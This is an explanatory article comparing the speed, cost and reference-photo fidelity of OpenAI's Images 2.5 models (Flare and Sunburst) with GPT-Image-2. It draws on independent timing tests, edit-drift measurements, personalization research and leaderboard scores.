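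The new "high" matches the old "medium", and the new "max" matches the old "high". Tosea found the same shift in 4K pictures (3,840 by 2,160 pixels). GPT-Image-2 used 13,342 tokens for one at "high", while the new models used 3,336 at "high" and 13,342 at "max".

A developer who changes the model's name in a program and leaves the quality at "medium" therefore gets 74% fewer output tokens. With three reference images attached, the cost of a slide falls from 6.4 cents to 3.2. It falls by only half because the prompt and reference images account for about two cents per slide at every setting. The saving comes from using fewer tokens, since slides with matching token counts cost the same on both models to within a tenth of a cent. The developer also gets a simpler picture, since Tosea saw flatter photography and more conventional layouts at the lower settings.

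Comparing the models at the same quality label distorts speed even more. GPT-Image-2 took 82.9 seconds at "high" and Flare averaged 19.7, which makes Flare look 4.2 times as fast. Flare was about 2.5 times as fast at the same token count, and using a quarter of the tokens made it another 1.7 times as fast. In Tosea's tests, switching GPT-Image-2 from "high" to "medium" cut its time by 55%, so developers could already halve the wait without a new model if they accepted a simpler picture.

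Leaving the setting on "auto", the default for both 2.5 models, doesn't solve the problem. In Tosea's runs, images made on "auto" usually used 1,413 tokens, but one Flare image used 628, which matched none of the named settings.

Matching token counts is a fair method only if the pictures are about equally good, and Tosea's results suggest that they were. All three models rendered every heading and figure correctly across the 15 slides in the main comparison. Tosea also preferred the new models' layouts before checking which model had made which slide, although this was one company's judgment of five pages.

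Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, has broader evidence from tracking GPT-Image-2 at "high" and Flare at "max", the two settings with matching token counts. Its page *GPT Image 2 (high) Quality, Generation Time & Price Analysis* gives the older model an Elo score of 1,197, and its Japanese-language page *GPT Image 2.5 Flare (max) 品質・生成時間・料金分析* gives Flare about 1,186. At those scores, voters would prefer the older model's picture about 52% of the time. The scores come from snapshots more than two months apart, so even that small gap may not be real.

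The firm also charts how long each model takes to generate an image, how much that time varies and how it changes over three months. Readers can use these charts to check whether the launch-day gap lasted, although the firm's text doesn't give the times in seconds.

### Two more sets of timings

Anvisha Pai, chief executive of the design-tool company Moda, gave all three models the same 12 prompts through fal, a company that hosts image models. She also ran two of the prompts, a concert poster and an overhead photograph of a pizza, at every quality setting. She published the results in *GPT Image 2*, *GPT Image 2.5 Flare* and *GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst*.

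With every model set to "high", the median time was about 116 seconds for GPT-Image-2, 31 for Sunburst and 22 for Flare. Pai concluded that OpenAI's "up to 50 percent" understated the improvement. But "high" was not equivalent across the models. Fal bills by the token, and its list price for a square picture at "high" was 21.1 cents on GPT-Image-2 and 5.3 cents on Flare, so Flare was using about a quarter as many tokens.

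Segmind made the same kind of comparison when it reported a sevenfold speedup, from 152.8 seconds to 21.9 for a square picture at the "high" setting. The older model's time comes from a test Segmind ran the day before with a different prompt, reported in *AI Image Gen Pricing Compared* (2026).

Both testers also published enough detail for a fairer comparison. The table below pairs settings that use the same number of tokens or have nearly the same list price on fal.

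| Picture | Setting on GPT-Image-2 / 2.5 | GPT-Image-2 | Sunburst | Flare | Flare's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmind, square | low / low | 14.5 s | 16.0 s | 15.4 s | None (6% longer) |
| Pai, poster | low / low | 20 s | 13 s | 17 s | 15% |
| Pai, pizza | low / low | 17 s | 12 s | 11 s | 35% |
| Segmind, landscape | medium / high | 38.0 s | 31.1 s | 20.3 s | 47% |
| Segmind, square | medium / high | 53.0 s | 33.2 s | 21.9 s | 59% |
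| Pai, poster | medium / high | 44 s | 29 s | 21 s | 52% |
| Pai, pizza | medium / high | 51 s | 42 s | 22 s | 57% |
| Pai, poster | high / max | 110 s | 72 s | 47 s | 57% |
| Pai, pizza | high / max | 169 s | 129 s | 50 s | 70% |

At settings above "low", Flare took 47% to 70% less time than GPT-Image-2. Pai was therefore right that OpenAI's figure understated Flare's speedup on her prompts, though by much less than her medians suggest. Sunburst took 18% to 37% less time than GPT-Image-2 in these tests and Tosea's whenever the pictures used more tokens than "low" allows.

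At "low" the gain was small or absent. Fixed steps such as safety checks may take up most of a short wait, which would explain this. People who already used GPT-Image-2 for quick drafts at "low" probably noticed little change.

SiliconANGLE reported a different figure from OpenAI, that Flare was two to four times as fast as GPT-Image-2. Four times as fast would mean a 75% shorter wait, well beyond "up to 50%". This figure fits the tests better, since Flare was 1.9 to 3.4 times as fast with matching tokens above "low".

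These timings are noisier than the percentages suggest. Pai ran the poster and the pizza twice at "high", once in the set of 12 and once in the comparison of settings. Most repeats were within a few seconds of each other, but Flare took 34 seconds for the pizza in one run and 22 in the other. With the slower time, the reduction from GPT-Image-2's 51 seconds would be 33% instead of 57%. Flare also took 66 seconds for a simple logo, four times as long as for a product photo of the same size at the same setting.

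Segmind also requested JPEGs, the faster format, from GPT-Image-2 but PNGs from the new models, which probably made the new models look slightly slower than they were. Fal and Segmind both pass requests on to OpenAI, which may add some time. Tosea avoided these problems by using the same prompts, reference images and direct connection for every model.

The older model's speed is also uncertain. Everypixel's *GPT Image 2.0 Production Benchmark* (2026) reported 40 to 90 seconds per picture in May, while Pai's 12 pictures took 72 to 163 seconds in September. Different prompts, sizes and settings may explain the gap, but GPT-Image-2 may also have slowed down over the summer. If so, part of the measured improvement only made up for that slowdown.

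### Does the wait follow the token count?

If latency still rose steadily with the number of output tokens, as it did on OpenAI's older models, two of Tosea's timings would be enough to predict a third. GPT-Image-2 took 37.3 seconds for 1,413 tokens and 82.9 for 5,650. The extra 4,237 tokens took 45.6 seconds, or about 11 milliseconds each, which leaves about 22 seconds for everything else:

time in seconds ≈ 22 + 0.011 × output tokens

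With the unrounded rate, the formula predicts about 166 seconds for the 13,342-token 4K picture, but Tosea measured 92.4 seconds. The formula also overestimates the time for small pictures. It predicts about 24 seconds for 200 tokens, but Segmind's picture at that count took 14.5 seconds.

Segmind's results for GPT-Image-2 are even harder to reconcile with a fixed time per token. Using the same prompt, a square picture with 7,028 tokens took 152.8 seconds to generate, while a 4K picture with 13,346 tokens took 109.0 seconds.

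One explanation is that a billed token no longer represents a fixed amount of work. OpenAI could, for example, generate part of a 4K picture at a lower resolution and enlarge it, or divide the work among more chips. It hasn't said it does either, though it describes sizes above 2,560 by 1,440 pixels as experimental. Server load could also explain some of the difference, since each figure comes from one request.

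The subject of the picture may also affect how long it takes to generate. Pai's square pictures at "high" on GPT-Image-2 had the same list price, but the coffee dripper took 114 seconds and the pizza took 163. When she repeated the pizza, it took 169 seconds, which suggests that the picture was slow to generate or that the server was similarly busy both times.

Flare's times followed the token count more closely. In Segmind's test, it took 15.4 seconds for 200 tokens, 21.9 for 1,760 and 31.8 for 3,340. The 3,340-token picture, in 4K at "high", had eight times as many pixels as the square 1,760-token one but took only ten seconds longer.

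Tosea advises developers to shorten their timeouts (how long a program waits before giving up on a request) because Flare finishes a 4K picture in a third of the time GPT-Image-2 needed. That comparison has both models at "high", where Flare uses a quarter of the tokens. Tosea reports no time for 4K at "max", and the token count can't reliably predict it, so developers who need that combination should time it before shortening their timeouts.

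### How much time do reference images add?

Tosea attached reference images to every request, so its 47% applies to requests with reference images but doesn't measure how much those images slow generation. For a rough comparison, Segmind found that Flare took 21.9 seconds to create a square picture at "high" and 24.9 to edit it, while Sunburst took 33.2 and 40.9. Sending the original picture back to the model therefore seemed to add three seconds on Flare and nearly eight on Sunburst.

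In Pai's tests, recolouring the coffee dripper took 15 seconds longer than drawing it on Flare, and 14 seconds longer on GPT-Image-2. On Sunburst, both took 29 seconds. One request of each kind isn't enough to separate the effect of a reference image from ordinary variation, which reached 12 seconds when Pai repeated the same prompt on Flare. None of these tests used a photo of a real person or pet.

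### Waits in the ChatGPT app

Nobody appears to have published a controlled timing of Images 2.5 in the ChatGPT app, where most people use it. Reviewers, including those at TechRadar and Axios, agreed that it was faster but gave no times. TechRadar's reviewer, who had found the previous version a bit slow, welcomed the speed after a day of testing (*ChatGPT Images 2.5 is out*, 2026).

eesel's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 review* (2026) comes from someone who makes hundreds of images a week through the API for a company that sells an AI blog writer. The reviewer wrote that the 50% claim "held up" but also admitted to not using a stopwatch. An experienced user would probably notice if the wait had halved. But the same user would also notice a program finishing sooner because "high" now uses fewer tokens, and couldn't tell the two apart by feel.

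The API results don't carry over directly to the ChatGPT app, even though Flare is the default model there, according to SiliconANGLE's report on OpenAI's announcement. ChatGPT adds a chat model to the process, and the app's quality setting may differ from those in the tests. If the chat model took ten seconds with either image model, Tosea's averages would rise to 47.3 seconds for GPT-Image-2 and 29.7 for Flare, and the reduction would shrink from 47% to 37%. If ChatGPT also switched to a setting that uses fewer tokens, the reduction could be larger than in Tosea's test.

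Waits in everyday API use can be short, but these figures don't isolate the improvement. The page *OpenAI: GPT Image 2.5 Flare* on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, listed a median wait of 12.7 seconds just after the launch. That is close to Segmind's 13.6-second average for Flare, and shorter than the wait for most of the test pictures at "high". Customers were probably asking for lower settings much of the time.

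Flare was still slower than Google's competing model, Nano Banana 2. In Segmind's test, Nano Banana 2 made a picture of about one megapixel in 12.2 seconds, while Flare took roughly 20 seconds at "high" with a different prompt.

### Images 2.6

No independent timings of Images 2.6 appear to have been published in the month since its release. OpenAI says Flare 2.6 takes "as little as" six seconds at the "low" setting. Its predecessor, Flare 2.5, took 11 and 17 seconds at that setting in Pai's tests and 15.4 in Segmind's. Six seconds would be a reduction of 45% to 65%, but that is OpenAI's best case, while the Flare 2.5 times come from three ordinary requests.

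A fair test of 2.6 would need to match token counts again, since OpenAI warns that models can use different numbers of tokens at the same quality setting. It would also need to report the new complexity setting.

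## How does the model use a reference photo?

OpenAI's other main claim for Images 2.5 was that subjects would be more recognisable than with Images 2.0 when a user changes the setting, style or composition. It didn't promise an exact match, and it still warns in its developer guide that its image models may occasionally fail to keep a recurring character consistent between pictures.

Images 2.5 generates a picture from the text of the request and the reference photos supplied with it. People often call such pictures personalized, but the model is the same for every user, and uploading a photo of a dog doesn't adjust the model to that dog.

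### From the photo to a new picture

OpenAI hasn't explained how Images 2.5 encodes and uses a photo, but the developers of some comparable models have explained how theirs do. A 1,024 by 1,024 pixel photo consists of about 3.1 million numbers, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. An encoder compresses these, typically by dividing the photo into patches and representing each patch with a list of numbers.

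Some encoders capture what a photo shows, such as a brown dog on a beach, while others record its appearance closely enough that a decoder could nearly rebuild it. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes using both kinds for editing. The first kind helps the model understand the request, and the second provides the details that distinguish one brown dog from another.

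How much facial detail the model gets from a photo depends partly on how large the face is in pixels. Suppose the encoder uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A face 160 pixels across, as in a group photo, covers about 100 patches, and each eye is about two patches wide. In a close-up, a face 640 pixels across covers 1,600 patches, and each eye is about eight patches wide.

Next, the model has to combine the photo with the prompt. Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, described a simple way to do this in *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025). Its model puts the photo's tokens in the same sequence as the new picture's tokens and marks them so that the network can tell the two apart. The network can then use any part of the photo while generating each part of the new picture.

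It does so through attention, the operation with which a transformer mixes information from different tokens. For a patch *i* of the new picture, the network computes a score *s* for every token *j* it can draw on, including the photo's patches and the words of the prompt. It then turns the scores into weights:

weight of token *j* = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ)

Suppose the model is generating the corner of an eye in the new picture. The matching patch in the photo scores 4, and 100 other tokens score 0. The matching patch gets about 35% of the weight, and the other tokens share the rest. A real network repeats this many times with different scores, so it can recover more detail than it could in a single round. But the result is still a mixture of information from the photo, the prompt and the rest of the picture.

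The model then generates the new picture with the photo as a guide, but it doesn't paste pieces of the photo into the result.

### Does an edit redraw the whole picture?

When Images 2.5 edits a photo, it appears to generate the entire frame again, including the parts the user wanted to keep. An ordinary photo editor can change someone's shirt without altering the pixels of the face. OpenAI doesn't state outright that the model regenerates everything, but it tells developers to paste the approved edit into the original image themselves if part of the picture must stay identical to the pixel. That step would be unnecessary if the model left the rest of the image untouched.

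A mask, which is a second image of the same size that marks the area to change, only partly solves the problem. Some editing tools copy everything outside the mask from the original, so that area stays the same. OpenAI's models instead treat the mask as an extra instruction, and OpenAI warns that the model may not follow its exact shape. If a developer sends several photos, the mask applies only to the first.

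ChatGPT's selection tool has the same weakness. OpenAI warns on its help page that edits may extend beyond the area a user highlights, so someone who selects only the background behind a person should still check the face.

### Why a face can change when the prompt forbids it

One example in OpenAI's prompting guide dresses a woman in new clothes. The prompt includes instructions not to change her face, facial features, skin tone, body shape, pose or identity, and to preserve her expression, hairstyle and proportions. These are text instructions, so they make a changed face less likely but can't guarantee that the pixels stay the same.

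Even a very reliable model would make small errors. Suppose that 100 tokens cover a small face, and each has a 99% chance of closely matching the original, independently of the others. All 100 would then match only 37% of the time. Most mismatches would be too small to notice, but people are sensitive to slight changes around the eyes and mouth.

Many requests also require the face to change. In another of OpenAI's examples, the reference photo shows a woman in a museum, and the prompt asks for an image of her running from a bear at dusk, looking away from the camera, with dirt on her face. The photo doesn't show what she looks like from that angle or in that light, so the model has to fill in the missing details from patterns in its training data. This probably pulls unusual features toward more typical ones. For example, a bent nose may come out straighter in profile because most noses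 are straighter.

The chat model can weaken an instruction before it reaches the image model. OpenAI says the chat model automatically rewrites the prompt when a developer uses the Responses API. If it shortened a careful list of features to "keep her likeness", the image model would receive less detail. Developers can read the rewritten prompt in the response. ChatGPT also sends requests through a chat model before the image model, so it may rewrite prompts too.

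By default, the chat model in the Responses API chooses whether to edit a picture already in the conversation or create a new one. Developers can force an edit, but the request fails if there is no picture to edit.

A face can also drift when each edit starts from the previous result. If every edit made a person's jaw 2% wider, the jaw would be about 10% wider after five edits. Starting from the original photo each time would keep the error at 2%, but the user would have to request all the earlier changes again.

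### Training a model on one subject

Before image models could use reference photos well, people who wanted pictures of a particular dog usually had to train a model on photos of that dog. Two methods from 2022 made such training practical with only three to five photos.

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues introduced textual inversion in *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022). It leaves the image model unchanged and searches for a new "word" that makes the model produce the subject of the reference photos. This word is a list of numbers, in the same form the model uses for ordinary words. The user can then write prompts like "a painting of S* on the moon", where S* stands for the new word. Learning one subject took about two hours. The result fits in a tiny file, but a single word can't hold much detail about a face.

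Ruiz, Li and colleagues went further in *DreamBooth* (2022) by adjusting the model's own weights. To teach it a particular dog, for example, they paired photos of the dog with the phrase "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token that the model learns to connect with that dog. This training alone could make every dog the model drew look like the one in the photos, so they also trained it on pictures of other dogs generated by the original model. Training took about five minutes on one data-centre chip. In a survey, people judged DreamBooth's pictures more faithful to the subject in 68% of comparisons and textual inversion's in 22%.

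Adapters removed the need to train on each subject. An adapter is a small network that developers train once, on many images, to feed information from a photo into an existing image model. *IP-Adapter* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) has about 22 million parameters, far fewer than the image model it works with. *InstantID* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) specialises in faces. It uses a face-recognition network to extract a representation of the person's identity from a single photo, and separately gives the image model the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth.

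A face representation works well for new poses because face-recognition networks learn to ignore lighting and expression. For the same reason, it may leave out a haircut or a small scar. It's also little use for a dog or a mug. OpenAI promises better results for subjects in general, so Images 2.5 presumably relies on something broader.

| Approach | Photos needed | Preparation for each subject | Extra work for each picture |
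|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 3 to 5 | About two hours of training | Almost none |
| DreamBooth | 3 to 5 | About five minutes of training | None, but the user must store an adjusted model |
| InstantID | 1 | None | Encoding the face and running the adapter |
| Images 2.5 | 1 or more | None | Encoding and processing the photos |

Training can still make sense for someone who wants many pictures of the same subject. In Segmind's test, Flare took about three seconds longer to edit a picture than to create one. At that rate, the extra time would equal DreamBooth's five minutes of training after 100 pictures. The comparison is rough because the systems run on different hardware, and it leaves out the effort of setting up the training.

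Researchers in 2025 mostly tried to preserve a person's identity without training a model on each person. *Personalize Anything for Free with Diffusion Transformer* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an existing model could do this with no additional training. The method inserts the subject's tokens into the new picture during the early steps, when the broad shapes form. It then constrains the subject less, so that the subject can blend into the scene.

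ByteDance's *InfiniteYou* (2025) takes the adapter approach. Earlier adapters often fed in a face through the same attention layers that handle the prompt, where the two could interfere with each other. InfiniteYou adds the identity information through a separate path, to keep the face recognisable without making the model worse at following the prompt.

### The input fidelity setting

OpenAI used to let developers choose how strongly its model preserved details from a reference photo. In GPT Image 1 and 1.5, they could set input_fidelity to "low", the default, or "high", which OpenAI recommended for faces and logos.

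Under the pricing rules in OpenAI's *Images and vision* guide, a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel photo used 194 input tokens on GPT Image 1 at "low", which cost about 0.2 cents. At "high" it used another 4,160 tokens, which raised the cost to about 4.4 cents.

The setting added as many tokens for a square photo as GPT Image 1 used to generate a square picture at high quality, and the numbers also match for a portrait. "High" therefore seems to have given the model a second copy of the photo, in the same fine patches that it used for its own pictures. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

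Even at "high", GPT Image 1 preserved only the first photo with the finest detail, so OpenAI suggested combining faces from several photos into one image. GPT Image 1.5 preserved the first five photos at that level of detail.

OpenAI removed the choice with GPT-Image-2, which always uses high fidelity, so developers have to leave the setting out of their requests. The documentation for version 2.5 is less clear. OpenAI's guide describes input_fidelity only in a section on earlier models, and OpenAI says that section doesn't apply to Flare or Sunburst. The 2.5 prompting guide mentions the setting in its advice on putting a person into a new scene, but only to explain how to handle it on GPT-Image-2. The 2.5 models probably also always use high fidelity, since a return to "low" would make it harder to improve likeness. Developers switching from GPT Image 1 or 1.5 should test the old setting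 before copying it into new requests.

### How many photos can a request include, and what do they cost?

OpenAI's API reference lists a limit of 16 input images per edit for its GPT Image models. The guide for version 2.5 doesn't give a separate limit. In its example, OpenAI combines photos of a body lotion, a soap, a bath bomb and an incense kit into one picture of a gift basket.

The photos can show different subjects. One can supply a person, another the clothes and a third the background, but the model can identify each photo's role only from the prompt.

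OpenAI charges $8 per million tokens for input images, or $2 if it still has them cached from a recent request. In Tosea's test, the prompt and three reference images cost about two cents, so each image cost at most about 0.7 cents. Sixteen such images could cost up to 11 cents, about twice the price of generating a square picture at "high". Larger photos may cost more.

### Measuring likeness

Early testers such as Axios judged likeness by eye. Researchers often measure it with a face-recognition network instead. The network finds the face in each picture and turns it into a list of numbers, often 512 of them. It has learned from photos of many people to produce similar lists for the same person and different lists for different people. The usual score for two faces with lists *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity:

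similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The score is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Black Forest Labs used this method to measure how far a face had drifted from the original photo after each of several edits.

A score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because even two real photos of the same person don't score 1. Suppose real photos of one woman score 0.70 against each other on average, while photos of different women score 0.10. A generated picture of her that scores 0.55 is then three-quarters of the way from the average for different women to the average for her real photos.

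For pets and objects, researchers can measure similarity with a general image network instead of face recognition. The DreamBooth paper used a network called DINO. Different real photos of the same subject had an average similarity score of 0.774, which indicates how high a good result can be expected to score. Pictures made with the image model Stable Diffusion averaged 0.668 using DreamBooth and 0.569 using textual inversion.

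A model can also score very well by copying the face from the reference photo, with the same angle and expression, even if the user asked for a laughing face in profile. Xu and colleagues call this "copy-paste" in *WithAnyone* (2025). To detect it, they also compare the generated face with a different real photo of the same person. If the generated face is much closer to the reference photo than to the second one, the model has probably copied the reference photo.

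Face recognition also misses things that friends and family notice. The network learns to match people despite changes in age, hair and makeup, so a picture can pass as the right person while looking ten years too young. A missing mole may hardly affect the score. But a network trained on photographs may give a low score to a cartoon, painting or caricature that people easily recognise.

A model's design can inflate its score too. InstantID uses a face-recognition network to generate its pictures, so testing it with the same network would favour it over models that work differently. A fair test would use a separate network and ask people who know the subject to judge the likeness. It would also count the pictures in which the network can't find a face, since leaving them out would hide some of the worst failures.

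### Saved reference images in Images 2.6

Images 2.6 lets ChatGPT users keep a "persistent reference image" that they don't have to upload again for each edit, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new Images 2.6 update can bring your photos to life*. The reviewer thought this could be more useful in the long run than the release's other new feature, animated GIFs.

With Images 2.5, users attached a photo to each new request. According to Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT’s Images 2.5*, they clicked the "+" button, uploaded a photo or chose one from their ChatGPT library, and then selected "Create image". The library let them reuse a photo without uploading it again, but they still had to find and attach it.

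Developers could similarly upload a photo to OpenAI once and refer to it by an ID in later requests to the Responses API. They didn't have to send the file again, but the photo still counted as input every time the model used it.

The saved reference in ChatGPT probably works much the same way, with the app giving the model the stored photo for each picture. If so, the model doesn't learn the person's face over time, and the tenth picture should be no more faithful than the first. The feature could still reduce drift in a long series of edits if ChatGPT gives the model the original photo along with the latest result.

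OpenAI had been working on something similar for months. In April, Android Authority's *Is this a good idea?* (2026) reported an unfinished "Reference photo" option in a test version of the ChatGPT app for Android. It was under Memories, which holds what ChatGPT remembers about a user. People could take a selfie or choose an existing photo, then replace or delete it later. Android Authority switched on the upload screen but couldn't get ChatGPT to use the photo, so the finished feature may work differently.

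A saved photo is most convenient for someone who makes many pictures of the same subject, but it can go out of date. If a user grows a beard or a puppy becomes an adult dog, new pictures may keep showing the old appearance until the user replaces the photo.

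## How faithful were the results to people's photos?

Reviewers who gave Images 2.5 real photos mostly found that the subjects stayed recognisable. But they published only a handful of pictures of people, and almost none beside a matching picture from Images 2.0. Blind votes on edited images are stronger evidence of an improvement. Based on the scores, voters would choose Sunburst's edit over GPT-Image-2's about 58% of the time. Still, they were choosing the edit they preferred, which isn't always the one that looks most like the person in the photo.

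### Tests on portraits

The most detailed photo test is PhotoWorkout's *We Ran OpenAI’s New Image Model on Real Photos* (2026). Andreas De Rosi, who edits the photography site, gave Sunburst four unmodified photographs with one prompt each and didn't touch up the results.

| Photo | Request | What stayed the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual portrait against a plain wall | Dramatic studio lighting | Face, expression, cap, jacket and a visible earbud | Light from one side, dark background |
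| Red-rock mountains | Winter | Ridge lines, wooden fence and cabins | Snow and an overcast sky |
| City street at midday, seen from above | Rainy night | Building front, trees, planters and viewpoint | Neon signs, wet reflections and lit windows |
| Flowers in front of a pylon and a fence | Black studio background | Petals, buds, stems and their arrangement | Everything behind the flowers |

De Rosi wrote that AI editing usually does badly on portraits, and he called the preserved identity a pleasant surprise. But this was a fairly easy test of likeness, because the person's pose, angle and expression stayed the same, so the model could base each part of the face on the matching part of the photo. It would have had to invent much more to show the same person laughing in profile.

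When he zoomed in, he also found that fine textures, small text and exact details differed from the original photos, because the model regenerates the whole frame. He recommends Sunburst for trying out ideas, such as previewing a lighting setup before a shoot, but not for any picture that must remain a truthful record.

PhotoWorkout calls the model a clear step up from the last generation. The article's images show that Sunburst kept the face. The site tested GPT-Image-2 earlier in the year, but the article doesn't show that model's edits of the same four photos, so readers can't tell whether it would have lost the face.

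Elton Jones of Tom's Guide used two photos of himself, asking to see how he would have looked in the 1980s and then to become the star of an action-film poster. He mentioned his face only in the poster prompt, where he told the model to keep his face and recognisable features highly consistent with the photo. Jones was pleased with both results but didn't say how closely either face matched, so his test doesn't show whether that instruction helped.

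Jones's approval is useful evidence because he knows his own face far better than a stranger does. But he also wrote that he hadn't used ChatGPT Images in a while, so he was poorly placed to judge how much version 2.5 had improved on 2.0. The prompts he chose also favored the model, because ChatGPT suggested them and OpenAI had promoted a 1980s portrait in its launch post.

His article lists a harder prompt but doesn't show a result. The prompt is for seven portraits of the same person, with the same face and age, in roles such as astronaut, medieval knight and 1940s detective. Those portraits would have tested whether the likeness holds from one picture to the next, which two separate pictures can't show.

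The photography site PetaPixel tried turning a photo of Jordan Drake, one of its staff, into an image of a knight, according to gen-ai.news' *I Turned Jordan Drake Into a Knight Using ChatGPT’s New Image Model* (2026). The summary explains that the task is difficult because the model has to keep a person's features while adopting a very different style, but it doesn't describe how much the knight looked like Drake.

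TechRadar's Graham Barlow wrote after 24 hours of testing that the new version gave better results with recognisable people and portraits. He said this in one sentence near the end of a review of the editing tools, Sketch and templates, and didn't describe a portrait test. The claim may be based on his own pictures or repeat OpenAI's description of the update.

### A cat, a tattoo and a chart

Axios based its favourable verdict partly on a photo of Raven, a cat belonging to its journalist Ina Fried. ChatGPT suggested several ways to depict Raven, including as a film noir detective, in a stained-glass window and in a Renaissance portrait. One favourite was a mock anatomical diagram that labelled her eyes "gaze of judgment" and her brain "treat detection organ".

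While working on the cat, ChatGPT displayed reasoning notes that mentioned preserving Raven's "wonderfully unimpressed expression". The notes don't show whether the image model kept the expression as the chat model intended, but Axios was satisfied that the pictures captured the cat.

In another test, Axios uploaded a photo of a friend's arm tattoo with a description of what she wanted around it. ChatGPT returned four designs, each shown next to the existing tattoo. The friend asked for lighter areas and circled a part she wanted changed. After seeing the revisions, she asked for something in between, which ChatGPT also managed.

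This is a good test of following instructions over several rounds, but Axios didn't report whether the existing tattoo stayed the same line for line, which we would need to know to judge fidelity. Even a small shift would matter to a tattoo artist working from the picture, because the new lines have to meet the ink already on the arm, though it wouldn't matter if the picture were meant only to show the idea.

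Axios was disappointed with one result, a logo for its coverage of the 2028 Olympics. Its request included the Axios logo and ruled out the word "Olympics" and the rings. Axios found the first version "a bit underwhelming", so it suggested a sun behind a downtown skyline and got something more compelling. ChatGPT then applied the new design to a range of merchandise. Axios's complaint was about the design, and it didn't say that the model had distorted its logo.

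On launch day, Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, gave Sunburst a chart of how much OpenAI's researchers were spending on coding agents and asked it to "add a raccoon scientist studying the chart thoughtfully". The result has a readable title, labelled axes and a line that climbs to about $600 a day by late August. A raccoon in glasses and a lab coat sits in front of the chart with a clipboard, a mug and three books with legible titles.

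Willison posted the original chart and the result without giving a verdict. Even a slight shift in a chart's line changes the figures it shows, so a chart that looks right may still be inaccurate. Checking this one would mean laying one chart over the other and comparing the line at several dates. A picture of a cat in a stained-glass window doesn't need the same precision, so success with one kind of picture is weak evidence of success with the other.

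### Noise, overdone detail and small lettering

The clearest criticism was about texture, which OpenAI had promised would be richer and feel more natural. Two days after the launch, TechRadar's *‘The noise patterns are awful’* reported complaints from Reddit users about noise, meaning speckles or grain that don't belong in the scene. Eric Hal Schwartz ran his own tests and agreed, describing a "synthetic fuzz" over the sharpest images.

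Carat, which sells access to image models, reported similar complaints from the first day in its *GPT Image 2.5 Guide* (2026). In the most widely shared critical posts, users compared Images 2.5 with Google's Nano Banana Pro on the same reference photo and said OpenAI's version had overdone the detail and looked artificial. Others reported blotchy colour in scenes with many elements. Carat doesn't say how many people complained, and people who post about a new model are more likely than other users to have had an unusually good or bad result.

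A noisy portrait can still resemble the person if the shape of the face, the distance between the eyes and the line of the jaw are correct. But texture also affects likeness. A model that exaggerates pores and creases can make someone look ten years older without changing the position of their features. Axios liked the new version but noticed that its pictures sometimes still had hallmarks of AI.

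Small lettering was another weak point. Carat gave Flare and Sunburst a café scene with Korean signs. Both models wrote the large words correctly, but Flare smeared the strokes on a small menu board, while Sunburst kept most of them legible. This and De Rosi's finding about small text suggest that a name on a football shirt or a dog's collar is more likely to be garbled than a headline on a poster.

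### What happens after several edits?

Tosea, the slide-tool company that produced the most careful timings, also measured drift. It gave each model the same finished slide and asked for three edits in a row, each made to the previous result. The edits were to rewrite a heading, change a figure from 98.4% to 99.2% and replace a sentence on the other side of the slide.

Tosea then counted the share of pixels that differed noticeably from the original slide.

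| After | GPT-Image-2 | Sunburst | Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| First edit | 5.6% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| Second edit | 8.1% | 6.8% | 6.7% |
| Third edit | 11.4% | 9.9% | 9.2% |

After three edits, Sunburst had changed 13% fewer pixels than GPT-Image-2, and Flare 19% fewer. All three models made every requested change correctly. Tosea pointed out that the older model could therefore already do this kind of work, and called the improvement incremental.

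Most of Sunburst's lead over GPT-Image-2 came from the first edit. The lead was 1.5 percentage points after one edit and still 1.5 points after three, so the two models' images moved equally far from the original over the second and third edits.

Tosea's figures for individual edits look better for Sunburst. Sunburst's three edits changed 4.1%, 3.1% and 2.8% of the pixels, compared with 5.6%, 4.9% and 4.9% for GPT-Image-2. Tosea presumably compared each picture with the previous one. GPT-Image-2's three figures add up to 15.4%, well above its total of 11.4%, so it must have changed some of the same pixels more than once. Sunburst's figures add up to 10.0%, almost exactly its total.

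Sunburst was therefore steadier from one edit to the next, but closeness to the original photo matters more for likeness. Someone restoring an old family portrait in three steps cares whether the final face matches the photo, even if each step changed little.

These totals may also include the changes Tosea asked for, since it doesn't mention leaving out the edited areas. If the new heading, figure and sentence accounted for three percentage points of each total, the unrequested change would be 8.4% for GPT-Image-2, 6.9% for Sunburst and 6.2% for Flare, so the reductions would be 18% for Sunburst and 26% for Flare. Tosea used only one slide and one series of edits per model, so another attempt could give a different result.

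The test shows little about faces, because it counts every pixel equally. In a picture of 2,048 by 1,152 pixels, a face 200 pixels wide and 250 tall covers about 2% of the area. A model could replace that face with a stranger's and, if it changed nothing else, still score better than any of the three models did after one edit. De Rosi's relit portrait would score very badly, because new lighting changes nearly every pixel, yet he found the face intact.

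Carat's editors took one fashion photo and edited it repeatedly with Images 2.0 and with 2.5. With 2.0, the colours burned out and the person became badly distorted, while 2.5 kept the person and the clothes intact.

Carat's is the only photo test described here that shows a person edited by both model generations, so it bears most directly on OpenAI's claim. It also shows a much larger difference than Tosea found. Carat's photo may have gone through more edits, letting small errors build up further, and people notice damage to a face sooner than damage to a slide. But Carat doesn't give the number of edits, the prompts or the quality settings, and it was advertising unlimited use of the new model to subscribers at the time.

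### How blind votes become scores

Leaderboards avoid some of the problems with reviews, because voters don't know which model made which picture. If one model's Elo score is *d* points higher than another's, the share of votes it should win against that model is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Soon after the September launch, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* gave Sunburst 1,195 points, Flare 1,189 and GPT-Image-2 1,171. Sunburst's 24-point lead over GPT-Image-2 means it should win about 53% of comparisons between the two.

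Each of the three scores was based on at least 13,000 votes and had a margin of error of 9 points. Sunburst's lead was small but probably real. Assuming independent errors, it was probably between 11 and 37 points, equivalent to winning 52% to 55% of votes. The 6-point difference between Sunburst and Flare could easily be due to chance.

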